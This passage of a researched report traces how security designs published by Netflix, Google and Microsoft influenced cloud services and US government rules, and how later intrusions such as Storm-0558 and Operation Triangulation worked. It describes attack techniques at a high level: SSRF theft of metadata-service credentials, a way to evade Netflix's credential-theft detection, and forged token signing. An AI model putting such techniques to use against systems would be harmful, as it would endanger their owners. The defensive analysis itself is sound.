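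Other companies also found the tools hard to adapt to their own needs. *Comparisons*, written by the makers of Cloud Custodian, another cloud management tool, says that many of the rules in the Simian Army's Janitor Monkey were too specific to Netflix. Security Boulevard's *Least privilege automated and gift wrapped for you* (2021) praises Repokid and similar tools but says companies still face a "high bar" in putting least privilege into practice.

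### Did Amazon and Google copy Security Monkey?

Netflix retired the Simian Army and moved some of its functions to newer projects. It then limited work on Security Monkey to minor bug fixes and announced that the tool would reach end of life in 2020. Netflix's *Security Monkey* (2014) directs Amazon customers to AWS Config and Google customers to Cloud Asset Inventory, which the cloud companies run themselves.

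These services do much of what Security Monkey did. Amazon had a chance to learn from it, because Netflix was one of Amazon's biggest cloud customers and had used the tool for three years before releasing it. But Netflix doesn't claim that either company copied it, and each could have had the idea independently, since anyone with thousands of cloud settings needs a record of what changed. Security Monkey began monitoring AWS Config's settings in September 2016, so customers could use either or both for years.

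Amazon probably developed the idea independently rather than taking it from Netflix. It also has an advantage no customer can match, because it runs the systems that store the settings. Security Monkey had to query Amazon repeatedly for them, and its developers had to keep up with every new service. By 2016 a single release added more than two dozen kinds of item to monitor. Either way, Netflix had good reason to leave that work to Amazon.

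### Stolen cloud credentials

Netflix's clearest influence on Amazon came from research on the theft of temporary credentials. A program on an Amazon server often needs permission to use other services, such as file storage. It gets temporary credentials from the instance metadata service, a small web service that answers only requests from that server. The credentials last up to six hours.

But attackers can sometimes make the server send the request for them, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Suppose a website lets users add a profile picture by pasting a link. If an attacker pastes the address of the metadata service, a badly written website may fetch and display the server's credentials.

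In August 2018 the Netflix engineer William Bengtson published *Detecting Credential Compromise in AWS*, which describes a method meant to detect stolen credentials without first knowing every address the company was using. Netflix had hundreds of thousands of servers with constantly changing addresses, and Amazon limited how quickly customers could request data. Listing all the servers took several hours, according to tl;dr sec's identically titled summary of Bengtson's talk.

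The solution was to treat the first use of each credential as legitimate. The system records the address it came from and raises an alarm if the credential later appears at a different one. Credentials expire after about six hours, so the system covers all of them within that time of being switched on. If a thief uses a credential first, the system records the wrong address, but the real server's next request still sets off the alarm. Amazon's logs arrive 15 to 20 minutes late, so a thief has at least that long before the alarm is raised.

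Like Swire's hidden camera, this defense benefits from secrecy. Anyone who reads Bengtson's paper learns to avoid detection by using the stolen credentials through the victim's own server, so that the address never changes. Netflix lost some surprise by publishing, but other Amazon customers got a method and sample code they could use.

Bengtson also wanted to prevent the theft. Google's cloud already required an extra line, or header, in every request for credentials, which stops simple SSRF because the attacker can choose the request's address but not its headers. Bengtson asked the AWS team that builds its software development kits to add such a header. The team refused because another team at Amazon wasn't expecting it.

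Bengtson then noticed that most of the kits already sent a header identifying themselves, but the Ruby kit didn't. He wrote the missing code, and Amazon accepted it. He also persuaded the Java and Python teams to use clear identifying headers, then asked Amazon to promise not to change them. A customer could now put a filter in front of the metadata service and block any request without an identifying header. Netflix Skunkworks' *AWS Metadata Proxy* (2018) is a small example of such a filter. Another, *ec2-metadata-filter*, drew on Netflix's blog post about the problem.

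In November 2019 Amazon released a redesigned metadata service, IMDSv2. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that a program must first ask for a secret token, using a type of request that websites rarely pass on, and then include it whenever it asks for credentials. The service also refuses to issue a token if the request appears to have come through certain kinds of gateway. By default, the token can't travel beyond the server.

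The Capital One breach came between Bengtson's research and the redesign. In July 2019 the bank disclosed that an intruder had stolen data on about 100 million Americans. The intruder had used a misconfigured web application firewall, a filter meant to protect websites, to get credentials from the metadata service. Two US senators then wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, calling for improvements to the service.

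Amazon mentioned neither Netflix nor Capital One in its announcement, but the contents suggest that Capital One's breach had more influence on the redesign. The first danger Amazon discussed was a misconfigured web application firewall, while Netflix had concentrated on flaws in applications. Amazon also rejected the fixed header that Bengtson had first requested, arguing that many SSRF flaws let attackers set headers as well. However, Amazon released the redesign, which also needed new software kits, less than four months after Capital One's disclosure, so it may have begun work before the disclosure.

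Netflix can take credit for the labels in Amazon's kits, because Bengtson wrote one of them and persuaded the other teams to add the rest, though this owed more to direct contact with Amazon's engineers than to publication. Netflix's work shows that people at Amazon knew about the problem by 2018, but the breach better explains the timing of the redesign.

The redesign didn't protect everyone either, because Amazon left the old version running so that customers' existing programs would keep working. Datadog's *Misconfiguration spotlight* describes a later case in which intruders used a known software flaw to steal credentials through the metadata service. Amazon still enabled the old version by default at the time.

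### Flaws in the defenders' tools

Netflix's security tools had security flaws. The company's *Security Bulletins* list two critical flaws in Dispatch, which helps organize the response to security incidents, and one in ConsoleMe, which employees use to request cloud permissions. Lemur, which manages the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, had the most trouble.

The 2023 Dispatch flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. An error message could reveal the secret key that Dispatch used to sign login tokens, so an attacker could forge a login for any account. According to the CVE Program's *Dispatch writes JWT tokens in error message* (2023), the attacker didn't need an existing account, but the flaw exposed only companies that used one particular login method. Those companies had to install the fix and replace the key.

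A 2024 flaw in ConsoleMe let users read files on the server and affected every version before 1.4.0, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5023* (2024). GitHub's *GHSA-3783-62vc-jr7x* (2024) credits Jay Dhulia with finding it. Dhulia also published the advisory in Netflix's own repository, which suggests that he worked on the tool rather than finding the flaw as an outsider.

Several Lemur flaws became public between May and August 2026. Someone using the name kuranikaran reported the first, according to Snyk's *LDAP Injection Affecting lemur package, versions [,1.9.0)* (2026). A flaw in the default settings, made public in June, let users with read-only access perform administrator tasks, including creating new certificate authorities. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48508* (2026) rates its severity at 8.8 and lists every version before 1.9.1 as affected. If that is right, the mistake was publicly visible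 for years, which supports Schneier's caveat that open code helps only if people study it.

The most severe of the Lemur flaws scored 9.9. OSV's *CVE-2026-55166* (2026) explains that a logged-in user could make Lemur send requests to internal addresses, possibly including the metadata service, and so obtain cloud credentials. Netflix had warned other companies about this kind of theft eight years earlier. The first fix checked new entries but not changes to existing ones, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-71303* (2026). Version 1.9.3 fixed the omission.

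No public evidence shows that anyone used these flaws in a real attack. RadicalNotion.AI's *Netflix lemur Vulnerabilities* counts 18 recorded Lemur flaws since 2017, none in the US government's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. But public attack code exists for 12 of the 18, and the catalog can miss attacks, particularly on a program that relatively few companies run and whose users may not notice an intruder. The best-known leaks of Netflix's own shows came through its suppliers.

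### Who keeps the tools working?

An adopter that patched Lemur in May 2026 had to update it again in June and at least once more by August. Netflix made the safer settings the default in version 1.9.1, but they stayed off at companies that had explicitly turned them off, so upgrading alone might not have been enough.

Lemur's developers say they warn users about a week before fully disclosing a flaw. The warning gives a company time to find someone who can install the update, but attackers also learn from it that there is a flaw to look for. The developers add the fix to the public code before they publish the full explanation, so someone who reads the change quickly may be able to work out the flaw.

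Netflix archived BLESS because other certificate tools had appeared and Amazon had improved its own ways of managing access. This made sense for Netflix, which no longer had to pay engineers to maintain something it could get elsewhere. But a company with 10,000 servers that trust a BLESS key has to change the settings on all of them before it can fully replace BLESS. Until then, it needs its own programmers to find and fix flaws, because Netflix no longer updates the tool.

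Security Monkey was written for Python 2.7, which Python's developers stopped supporting in January 2020. A company that still runs it therefore depends on two abandoned pieces of software that have permission to read the settings of every cloud account they monitor.

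## How the published designs entered standards and government rules, 2004–2026

Companies chose whether to copy the published designs, but a government can require its agencies and their suppliers to adopt them. From 2021, the US government issued rules much like Google's BeyondCorp and Microsoft's SDL. The rules cite the SDL but rarely mention Google's articles.

### Zero trust before Google

In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an international group of security specialists, began to argue that companies could no longer rely on a guarded boundary around their networks. TechTarget's *The history and evolution of zero-trust security* describes the forum's alternative, "deperimeterization", as several levels of security controls, including encryption. In a 2007 document, the US Defense Department set out a similar plan, called "black core", to secure each transaction instead of the edge of the network.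 In 2010 John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the idea "zero trust" and proposed a network design based on it.

The idea was ten years old, and the name "Zero Trust" was four years old, when Google published its first BeyondCorp article in December 2014. In a June 2019 post on Google's security blog, Google employees Lior Tishbi, Puneet Goel and Justin McWilliams wrote that BeyondCorp "has also become known as Zero Trust in the industry", which slightly blurs this history by implying that Google's name came first.

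### A reading list for the Pentagon

The clearest government citation of BeyondCorp comes from the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside experts who advise the US Secretary of Defense. In *The Road to Zero Trust (Security)*, board members DelBene, Medin and Murray (2019) urged the Defense Department to stop trusting its own networks. They compared an old network to a house where people lock only the front door, and a modern one to an apartment building where sensible tenants also lock their own doors.

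Their reading list has five items on the basics of zero trust, including Google's "BeyondCorp Research Papers" and Kindervag's November 2010 report. They also gave military organizations eight questions to ask themselves, two of which come very close to Google's design. One is whether a device's health affects, in real time, what it can reach. The other is whether the organization plans to connect all its critical services directly to the internet. Google was the best-known example of a large organization that had done something like that.

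The citation may have resulted as much from who was on the board as from the articles. Medin was a Google vice president and DelBene a Microsoft executive, so the board could have known about BeyondCorp even if Google had published nothing. The articles gave the board something to hand to officials who had never worked at Google.

### The standard that leaves Google out

The board could only advise, and later rules relied instead on a document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for federal agencies. According to the *Zero Trust Architecture* page from NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, the work began in late 2018 with the council of federal chief information officers.

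*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), better known as SP 800-207, divides an access system into three parts. A policy engine decides whether to allow a request, a policy administrator carries out the decision, and a policy enforcement point stands between the user and the resource. In Google's system, the Access Control Engine makes the decision and the access proxy enforces it.

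Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain the aim of zero trust. Once passengers pass the security checkpoint, everyone in the boarding area is trusted, and the checkpoint can't check them again. A zero trust design moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource to keep the trusted area behind it small.

The scheme closely matches BeyondCorp, but Rose and colleagues cite a different source for part of it, an access control standard called XACML 2.0. In their history of zero trust, they credit the Defense Department, the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. Neither the text nor the references name Google or BeyondCorp. The September 2019 draft of NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* credited only the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. The writers revised the history for the final version, adding the Defense Department but still leaving out Google. They had no rule against citing companies, since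 their footnotes link to an Amazon notice about an outage and a Cloudflare article about an attack.

BeyondCorp may have influenced Rose and colleagues indirectly through *Zero Trust Networks*, a 2017 book by Evan Gilman and Doug Barth that contains a case study of it. Rose and colleagues cite the book on a different subject, the separation of messages that control a network from messages that carry its data. They evidently had access to a description of BeyondCorp, but it is unclear whether they used it.

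The omission looks stranger because Rose and colleagues write in an appendix that nobody had rigorously examined how employees behave in a zero trust organization, mainly because there were no large cases to analyze. By then Google had published six articles about a very large case, including figures on help desk requests. Perhaps the drafters did not think they could analyze a company's account of itself. That would be fair, since Google gave no raw data and no figures on break-ins.

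NIST's advice on migration also resembles Google's. An agency first lists its users, devices and business processes, then picks a process where a mistake would do little harm and writes access rules for it. It initially runs the rules in "reporting-only mode", letting most requests through and comparing the logs with the new policy. Then it tightens the rules and chooses the next process. Google had done much the same with its traffic monitor, though NIST gives no thresholds like Google's 99.99%. Network engineers commonly test a rule before enforcing it, so the similarity doesn't prove that NIST took the method from Google.

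NIST was more realistic than Google's early articles about how long old systems would stay in use. Rose and colleagues warned that most organizations would run old and new systems side by side "for an indefinite period". Google did not describe its own long tail of exceptions until 2023.

### From guidance to deadlines

In May 2021, after several serious intrusions into government and company networks, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028. The order, which names no company, required federal agencies to plan a move to zero trust and to use NIST's migration steps where appropriate.

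In January 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that can give agencies binding instructions, turned the plan into tasks. OMB's *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (2022), or M-22-09, gave agencies until the end of fiscal year 2024, in September, to complete them. It groups its goals under the five headings of a maturity model from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA): identity, devices, networks, applications and data. The model also describes stages, up to "Advanced" and "Optimal", so agencies can track their progress.

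Several of the requirements are closer to BeyondCorp than anything in the NIST document is. When an agency decides what a user may access, it must consider at least one fact about the device as well as the user's identity. Employees should log in to applications rather than networks. Within a year, each agency also had to choose one internal system that required a login and was not accessible from the internet, and make it fully usable over the internet without a VPN.

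An agency might choose its travel expense system. Before the change, an employee in a hotel has to start the VPN to open the system. Afterward, she opens it directly in a browser and proves her identity with her government ID card. The system also checks her laptop, for example for missing patches. Someone who steals her password can't log in without the card.

OMB cites NIST, CISA and the Defense Department for all this, but never Google. Like NIST, it was willing to cite companies, and one footnote links to a Microsoft blog post about encrypted DNS in Windows 11. It also acknowledges that the concepts behind zero trust "are not new". Judging by its citations, the federal strategy descends from the forerunners through NIST, and BeyondCorp's part in that lineage is unproved.

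Google still benefited from OMB's strategy. It had introduced BeyondCorp Enterprise in January 2021, and after OMB issued the strategy, Google Cloud promoted the product to agencies as a way to meet its requirements. A company that publishes a design can benefit from a later rule that doesn't credit it, because it already has a product, a name and articles that fit the rule.

OMB's web page *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* gives the goal as a shared baseline of "early zero trust maturity", and OMB did not expect agencies to finish by the deadline. For the remaining practical work, NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes example systems that NIST built with 24 collaborators. Organizations are not legally required to follow this guide.

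### Microsoft's process in the reference column

The second line of influence is much easier to trace because NIST recorded the sources. Its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) lists practices that software producers should follow. NIST first issued it as a white paper in April 2020, a year before the executive order. The order called for guidance on software security, so NIST held a workshop in June 2021 and received more than 150 position papers, according to *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022). NIST published this revised framework in February 2022.

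Most of the framework is a long table. Each entry lists a practice, its tasks, some optional examples, and references to other documents on the same subject. One task is for producers to assess the risks to their software using threat modeling or a similar method. Readers can learn how to do this from the references, which include Microsoft's SDL.

*NIST SSDF*, a guide to the framework from ai-era.pages.dev, lists eight places where the references column cites Microsoft's SDL. The SDL therefore passes the test of citation, but these citations are weaker evidence of influence than they appear, because the column shows which documents agree with a task, not where NIST got it. The SDL is also only one of 18 sources the guide names in the column.

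But the 18 sources are not all independent of Microsoft. Three are guides from SAFECode, an industry association that Microsoft helped to found. Two others are ISO/IEC 27034, whose annex uses the SDL as its worked example, and BSIMM, which surveyed Microsoft in its first year. Microsoft therefore probably contributed more to the framework than the eight references show, though nobody can say how much more. Even if every mention of the SDL were removed, most of the tasks would still have support from other sources.

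### The form that suppliers had to sign

In September 2022, OMB memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to get a signed statement from software producers before using their products. The statement had to confirm that the producer followed certain secure development practices. CISA drew up a common form, which the White House approved in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

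Through that form, a process that Microsoft had made compulsory for its own engineers in 2004 had some distant effect on the paperwork of every company that wanted to sell software to the US government. Much of the process did not carry over. Microsoft's engineers had an advisor who stayed with the team and a final review that could send them back to an earlier phase, while a supplier in 2024 only had to complete a form. Agencies reading it, like readers of the SDL paper, could not tell whether the company did what it described. The main difference was that a supplier who lied to the government took a legal risk.

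The Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). OMB then ended the requirement on January 23, 2026, less than two years after the White House had approved the form, by rescinding M-22-18 and a companion memorandum. In the new memorandum, M-26-05, OMB called the old requirements "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). OMB also complained that they had ignored the dangers of insecure hardware.

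Agencies may still ask for the common attestation form, but each now decides for itself what assurance it needs, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for suppliers because ad hoc requests have replaced one standard process. Although the memorandum objected to paperwork, a company that sells to ten agencies could end up answering ten different questionnaires.

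Steve Lipner, who helped create the SDL and now runs SAFECode, disagreed with OMB about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he wrote that a company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the framework's requirements already. SAFECode's main complaint had been that the form covered only a subset of the framework, the opposite of OMB's complaint. Lipner and OMB could both be right about the burden, because Microsoft and other large producers already keep records of their security work, while a firm with twelve programmers may have to create them for the form.

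OMB's description of the requirement as "unproven" is the stronger part of its case. Proving that the requirement worked would have taken a comparison, such as one between the flaws found in software from companies that signed early and those found in software from companies that signed late. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison before OMB cancelled the requirement, so the cancellation is not evidence that the practices failed.

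M-26-05 removed the obligation to attest but did not change the Secure Software Development Framework or rescind the zero trust strategy. NIST has extended the framework with a companion document on building generative AI models, listed on NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page.

### What adoption has been shown to do

Agencies and companies have reported extensive adoption. In April 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the responsible agencies had completed 49 of 55 leadership and oversight requirements in Executive Order 14028. Many of these were tasks such as issuing guidance, so an agency could complete all of them and still have its personnel files stolen.

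When the research firm Gartner surveyed 303 security leaders in late 2023, 63% said their organizations had fully or partly implemented a zero trust strategy. Gartner added that such a strategy typically covers half or less of an organization's systems and reduces its overall risk by a quarter or less, though the risk figure is a judgment rather than a count of break-ins.

In a 2020 NIST publication, Rose and colleagues wrote that someone would have to develop ways to measure whether zero trust worked better than older defenses. M-22-09 did not provide any. Its tasks cover plans, inventories, login methods and encryption, which officials can check, but it sets no target for fewer or smaller intrusions.

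Even good records of intrusions might not settle the matter. Suppose that each of the 24 largest federal agencies has a 10% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and that zero trust would cut this to 5%. The expected number of breaches falls from 2.4 to 1.2. But if zero trust did nothing at all, the chance of seeing no more than one breach that year would still be

0.9^24 + 24 × 0.1 × 0.9^23 ≈ 29%

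Even if it worked as hoped, there would be a 34% chance of two or more. An official who claimed success or failure after one year would often be wrong. These numbers are invented, but real ones would be harder to interpret, because attackers also change their methods and agencies get better at noticing them.

DelBene and colleagues instead offered a single case, writing that zero trust rules would have stopped Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator privileges at the National Security Agency, from collecting such a broad range of documents. The case is a good argument for least privilege, because tighter permissions would surely have reduced what an ordinary administrator could read. It is a weaker argument for the rest of the design, because Rose and colleagues concede that an insider can still take whatever the job requires access to, and that an administrator who controls the policy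 engine can change its rules.

### Flaws in the products

Most organizations buy zero trust products instead of building their own as Google did, so they depend on the vendor's code. In August 2025, researchers from the security company AmberWolf presented flaws in several commercial zero trust products. Some let an attacker get past the login check or pose as another user. In one case, the vendor's service did not properly verify the digital signature that shows a login message is genuine.

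These are ordinary programming mistakes. They weaken the case for treating a purchase as proof of security, though they do not refute the principle that network location deserves no trust. The service that was supposed to check every request had failed to do so, and any survey taken the day before could have counted a customer as a successful adopter.

Such a mistake can also do much more damage than one in BeyondCorp, where Google put the gateway in front of its own applications. A vendor's gateway serves thousands of customers, so a single error can expose them all at once. A vendor that runs the service can also fix it for everyone at once, which Netflix couldn't do for the companies running its old tools. But customers usually can't inspect the service, and they have to rely on outsiders like AmberWolf to find what the vendor missed.

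Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that anyone who compromised the policy administrator could grant access to resources that should be off limits. They also found that no vendor sold a complete zero trust system and that products often depended on each other's private interfaces. A customer who learns of a serious flaw may therefore find it expensive to switch vendors.

### Would the rules have come anyway?

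The citations partly support the argument, at least for zero trust, that these standards and government rules could have been written without Google or Microsoft.

| Document | Company publication it cites |
|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board paper, 2019 | Google's BeyondCorp papers |
| NIST's SP 800-207, 2020 | None on BeyondCorp |
| Executive Order 14028, 2021 | None |
| OMB's M-22-09, 2022 | None on BeyondCorp |
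| NIST's SSDF 1.1, 2022 | Microsoft's SDL, among many sources |

The timing also suggests that SP 800-207 could have been written without BeyondCorp and with few changes. Rose and colleagues say that federal agencies had been hearing calls for this kind of security for more than a decade, and they describe older government programs for identifying users and tracking devices. Companies were moving their data to rented cloud servers and employees were working from home, so defenses around the office network protected less every year. When the White House finally gave orders, it was responding to intrusions, not a magazine article.

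The skeptic's case is weaker when it comes to practical details. Kindervag and the Jericho Forum supplied a principle and good reasons for it, but they could not say how many employees would be locked out on the first morning or what to do about an accounting program that works only on the old network. Google could answer such questions because it had kept help desk figures and traffic logs during its own move.

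Google's example matters most for the boldest demand in M-22-09, that agencies put an internal system on the open internet. That sounds like negligence to an official trained to keep such systems behind a firewall. A 2019 Defense Innovation Board paper had raised the same idea and referred readers to Google's articles. No document shows that OMB used BeyondCorp, and it may have reached the idea another way. But an official defending the requirement at a budget meeting in 2022 could point out that Google had already done this with most of its own applications.

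## Attacks on the publishing companies, 2017–2026, and how the intruders got in

After publishing their designs, all four companies suffered attacks on their systems, products or suppliers. This section classifies each attack by whether the intruders got in through something the company had published, something it had left undocumented, or a place where it hadn't applied its own published practice. Some attacks fit none of these categories because the intruders used a system that the published design didn't cover.

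### A key from 2016

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major attacks for the US government.

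The intruders, known as Storm-0558, didn't need passwords because they had a private signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. When a person logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token and signs it with a private key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox, so anyone with the key can make a token for any user.

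Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why a key for consumer accounts could open a government mailbox. In 2018 Microsoft began listing its consumer and business keys in one place, and updated its documentation to require that developers' programs check which kind of key had signed a token. But the code library it supplied checked only that the signature was genuine. When Microsoft's own mail developers switched to the shared list in 2022, they assumed that the library made both checks and did not add the missing one.

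This fits the last of the three possible answers best, because Microsoft had documented the right practice and its own team didn't follow it. The SDL should also have helped. When threat modeling the 2022 change, the mail team could have considered what would happen if someone presented a token signed with the wrong kind of key, but nothing public shows whether it did. An intruder could have read the same documentation and wondered which teams had forgotten the check. Microsoft doesn't know when Storm-0558 found the flaw, but speculates that the group found it by trial and error.

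The key was also still valid in 2023, although Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and the company stopped replacing them after that process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021. It had no alert for aging keys. Kerckhoffs's third principle, that keys must be easy to change, addresses this failure. If Microsoft had changed its keys every month, as the board suggested, a key stolen in 2021 would have been useless by 2023.

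Nobody has established how the intruders got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft wrote in a post that a signing system had crashed in April 2021, that a snapshot of the crash had accidentally included the key, and that the intruders had probably reached the snapshot through an engineer's account. By November the company had told the board it had found no such snapshot. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board, and was still investigating 46 hypotheses. Until the correction, customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw, and they couldn't have caught the error because Microsoft held all the evidence.

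The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its staff had written an alarm rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect unusual programs reading mailboxes. The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive licenses. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the intruders couldn't avoid leaving traces in the log. But they had no way to read the department's private rule, which was the kind of secret that Swire's hidden camera illustrates.

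The board recommended that cloud companies take a similar approach by putting a private marker in every genuine token, so that a forgery without it sets off an alarm. It warned that an intruder might notice and copy the marker, so this should only supplement other protections.

### What the board made of the Gates memo

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate", partly because other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. After Operation Aurora, for example, Google had begun keeping a database of many of the tokens it issued, so that it could reject any token it had not issued. It also replaced keys automatically where possible. CyberScoop's *Cyber review board blames cascading Microsoft failures for Chinese hack* pointed out that measures competitors already used would probably have prevented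 the breach.

The board then quoted the 2002 memo in which Bill Gates told employees to choose security over new features, and found that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". It recommended that the company consider giving security work priority over new cloud features, and publish a plan with dates for reform. Because the memo was public, the board could judge Microsoft by its own standard twenty-two years later.

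Microsoft's reply, which TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board slams Microsoft security failures* prints in full, acknowledged a need for "a new culture of engineering security in our own networks". The SDL documents describe how Microsoft builds products, with very little about how it runs its own accounts, keys and office systems, so they gave readers little basis for judging the security of those networks.

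### An old test account

On January 12, 2024, Microsoft detected another intrusion, this time by a Russian intelligence group it calls Midnight Blizzard. The group had tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts, sending its attempts through many home internet connections so they wouldn't stand out. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), one password worked on an old test account that didn't require a second proof of identity.

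The intruders used that account to take over an old test application that had high privileges in Microsoft's corporate systems. The application let them give their own applications access to employees' mailboxes, and they read the email of senior staff. Microsoft later reported that they had also accessed some of its source code and internal systems.

Microsoft said its policy would require multifactor authentication if the same team set up the account today, so the practice existed but nobody had applied it to this account. Least privilege had failed too, since a test application had no obvious need to access the whole company's mail. The SDL had a similar gap for old code. Guessing passwords on forgotten accounts is so common that an intruder wouldn't need published guidance to think of it, though the gap in the SDL might have suggested it.

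Microsoft's answer to both intrusions is the Secure Future Initiative, which it announced in November 2023, before the board reported. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), phishing-resistant logins now protect 99.97% of user-device combinations at the company. It has also removed 1.4 million unused applications and closed more than 732,000 resources to public access. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as reached, three as nearly complete and twelve as showing significant progress.

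Removing unused applications directly addresses the route Midnight Blizzard used. But coverage of 99.97% still leaves 300 of every million combinations unprotected, and the intruders needed only one account. The figures count protective measures rather than break-ins, and they come from the company being examined, as the bulletin counts did in 2005.

Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects Microsoft's claim that an earlier stage of its Secure Future Initiative was the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, because the company hadn't halted development of its main products as it had in 2002. Halting development is a fair test of priorities, though it is harder to do with a cloud service that changes every day than with a version of Windows.

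### Data in other companies' systems

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) warned in early June that criminals were stealing customer records by telephone. A caller pretended to be from the IT department and talked an employee through a settings page in Salesforce, a service companies use to store them. The employee typed in a code that connected the caller's own copy of a data export program to the company's account, and the caller used the program to download the records. The criminals did not exploit any flaw in Salesforce. They sometimes demanded a ransom months later.

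That same month, intruders got into one of Google's own Salesforce systems in a similar attack. Google disclosed it on August 5 in an update to its earlier warning. Before Google cut them off, the intruders took basic information about small and medium businesses, such as names and contact details, most of it already public.

Google's notice doesn't mention BeyondCorp, but the published design suggests why it may not have helped. The access proxy controls access to applications that Google runs, whereas Salesforce runs on another company's servers. Once an employee approves an export program, it can fetch data from those servers without passing through Google's proxy. Even if Google checks a laptop before allowing a Salesforce login, a deceived employee with a healthy laptop passes the check.

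The analysts' recommendations included limiting Salesforce logins to a company's own office and VPN addresses. Google's BeyondCorp articles had advised companies not to base trust on network location, but checking it alongside other things would make an intruder's export program harder to use. The same telephone script worked at many companies that had not published their security architectures, so there is little reason to think Google's articles helped the callers.

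Netflix's best-known leaks also came from outside its own systems. In April 2017 a hacker or group called The Dark Overlord released ten unaired episodes of *Orange Is the New Black* after Netflix refused to pay a ransom. The episodes came from Larson Studios, a Hollywood sound company that had worked on them. In August 2024 unreleased episodes of several other shows, including the animated series *Arcane*, appeared online, and Netflix said someone had compromised one of its post-production partners.

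Security Monkey, BLESS and Repokid protect Netflix's cloud accounts and servers, but not the copies of episodes that a sound studio keeps on its own computers. The thief who broke into such a studio had no use for Netflix's code, so keeping the three tools secret would not have prevented the theft of the shows.

### The iPhone's undocumented hardware

Operation Triangulation is the clearest case of intruders using something a company had left undocumented. The Russian security company Kaspersky noticed odd traffic on its office Wi-Fi, and in June 2023 it disclosed that spies had infected the iPhones of dozens of its employees. The campaign had begun by 2019. *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* (Schneier on Security, 2024) quotes an article that put the total at "dozens if not thousands" of phones.

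The attack started with an iMessage that infected the phone without the owner opening it. Its attachment exploited a flaw in a font instruction that dated from the early 1990s and that only Apple used. Apple had never documented the instruction, according to the Kaspersky analysis quoted in *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature* (Paganini, 2023). Another flaw let the attackers read and write the phone's memory. On most devices that would have been enough for full control, but recent iPhones have hardware that protects the most sensitive parts of the kernel's memory even from attackers with that access.

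The attackers got past this protection by using a second undocumented feature. Software controls many parts of a chip by writing to special memory addresses, and Apple's software includes a file that lists the address ranges for each part. The attackers could change the protected memory by writing to a set of addresses, most of which weren't in the file. Apple's software never used the feature, and Kaspersky guessed that engineers had built it for testing or left it in by mistake.

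Kaspersky (2023) suggested that the feature might have relied on security through obscurity. In its technical account, quoted in fernand0's *Operación triangulación*, the company added that hardware protections are useless if other hardware features can bypass them. Secrecy had not kept the attackers from learning about the feature. Kaspersky's researchers had to search through device files, source code and firmware for any reference to the addresses, and said that Apple's closed system made the work difficult and slow.

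If Kaspersky's guess is right, Apple wasn't relying on secrecy as a defense, because it may have forgotten that the chip had a feature that could change protected memory. Documenting every feature of the chip might still have helped, because an engineer would have come to this one and probably asked why it was there.

Secrecy may still have protected users from other attackers for several years. The feature existed in several generations of Apple's processors, and the public record shows only one group using it before Apple fixed the flaw in 2023, although a second group might have used it without leaving traces. If Apple had published the addresses and left the feature in place, many more attackers could have used it.

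Kaspersky doesn't know how the attackers learned about the feature. A leaked design document, an insider or very patient reverse engineering could each explain it. Secrecy can delay attackers who have to reverse engineer the feature, but not those who already have its documentation. Russia's security service, the FSB, accused US intelligence of the attacks and Apple of helping, but Kaspersky's findings don't show who was responsible.

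Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, including one for the same hardware flaw. In February 2025, Google's analysts caught a surveillance company's customer using parts of the kit. That summer, suspected Russian spies used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals had put it on fake Chinese finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. Kaspersky (2026), published the same month as Google's report, found that Coruna was an updated version of the Triangulation code and that the same author had written the core exploits in both.

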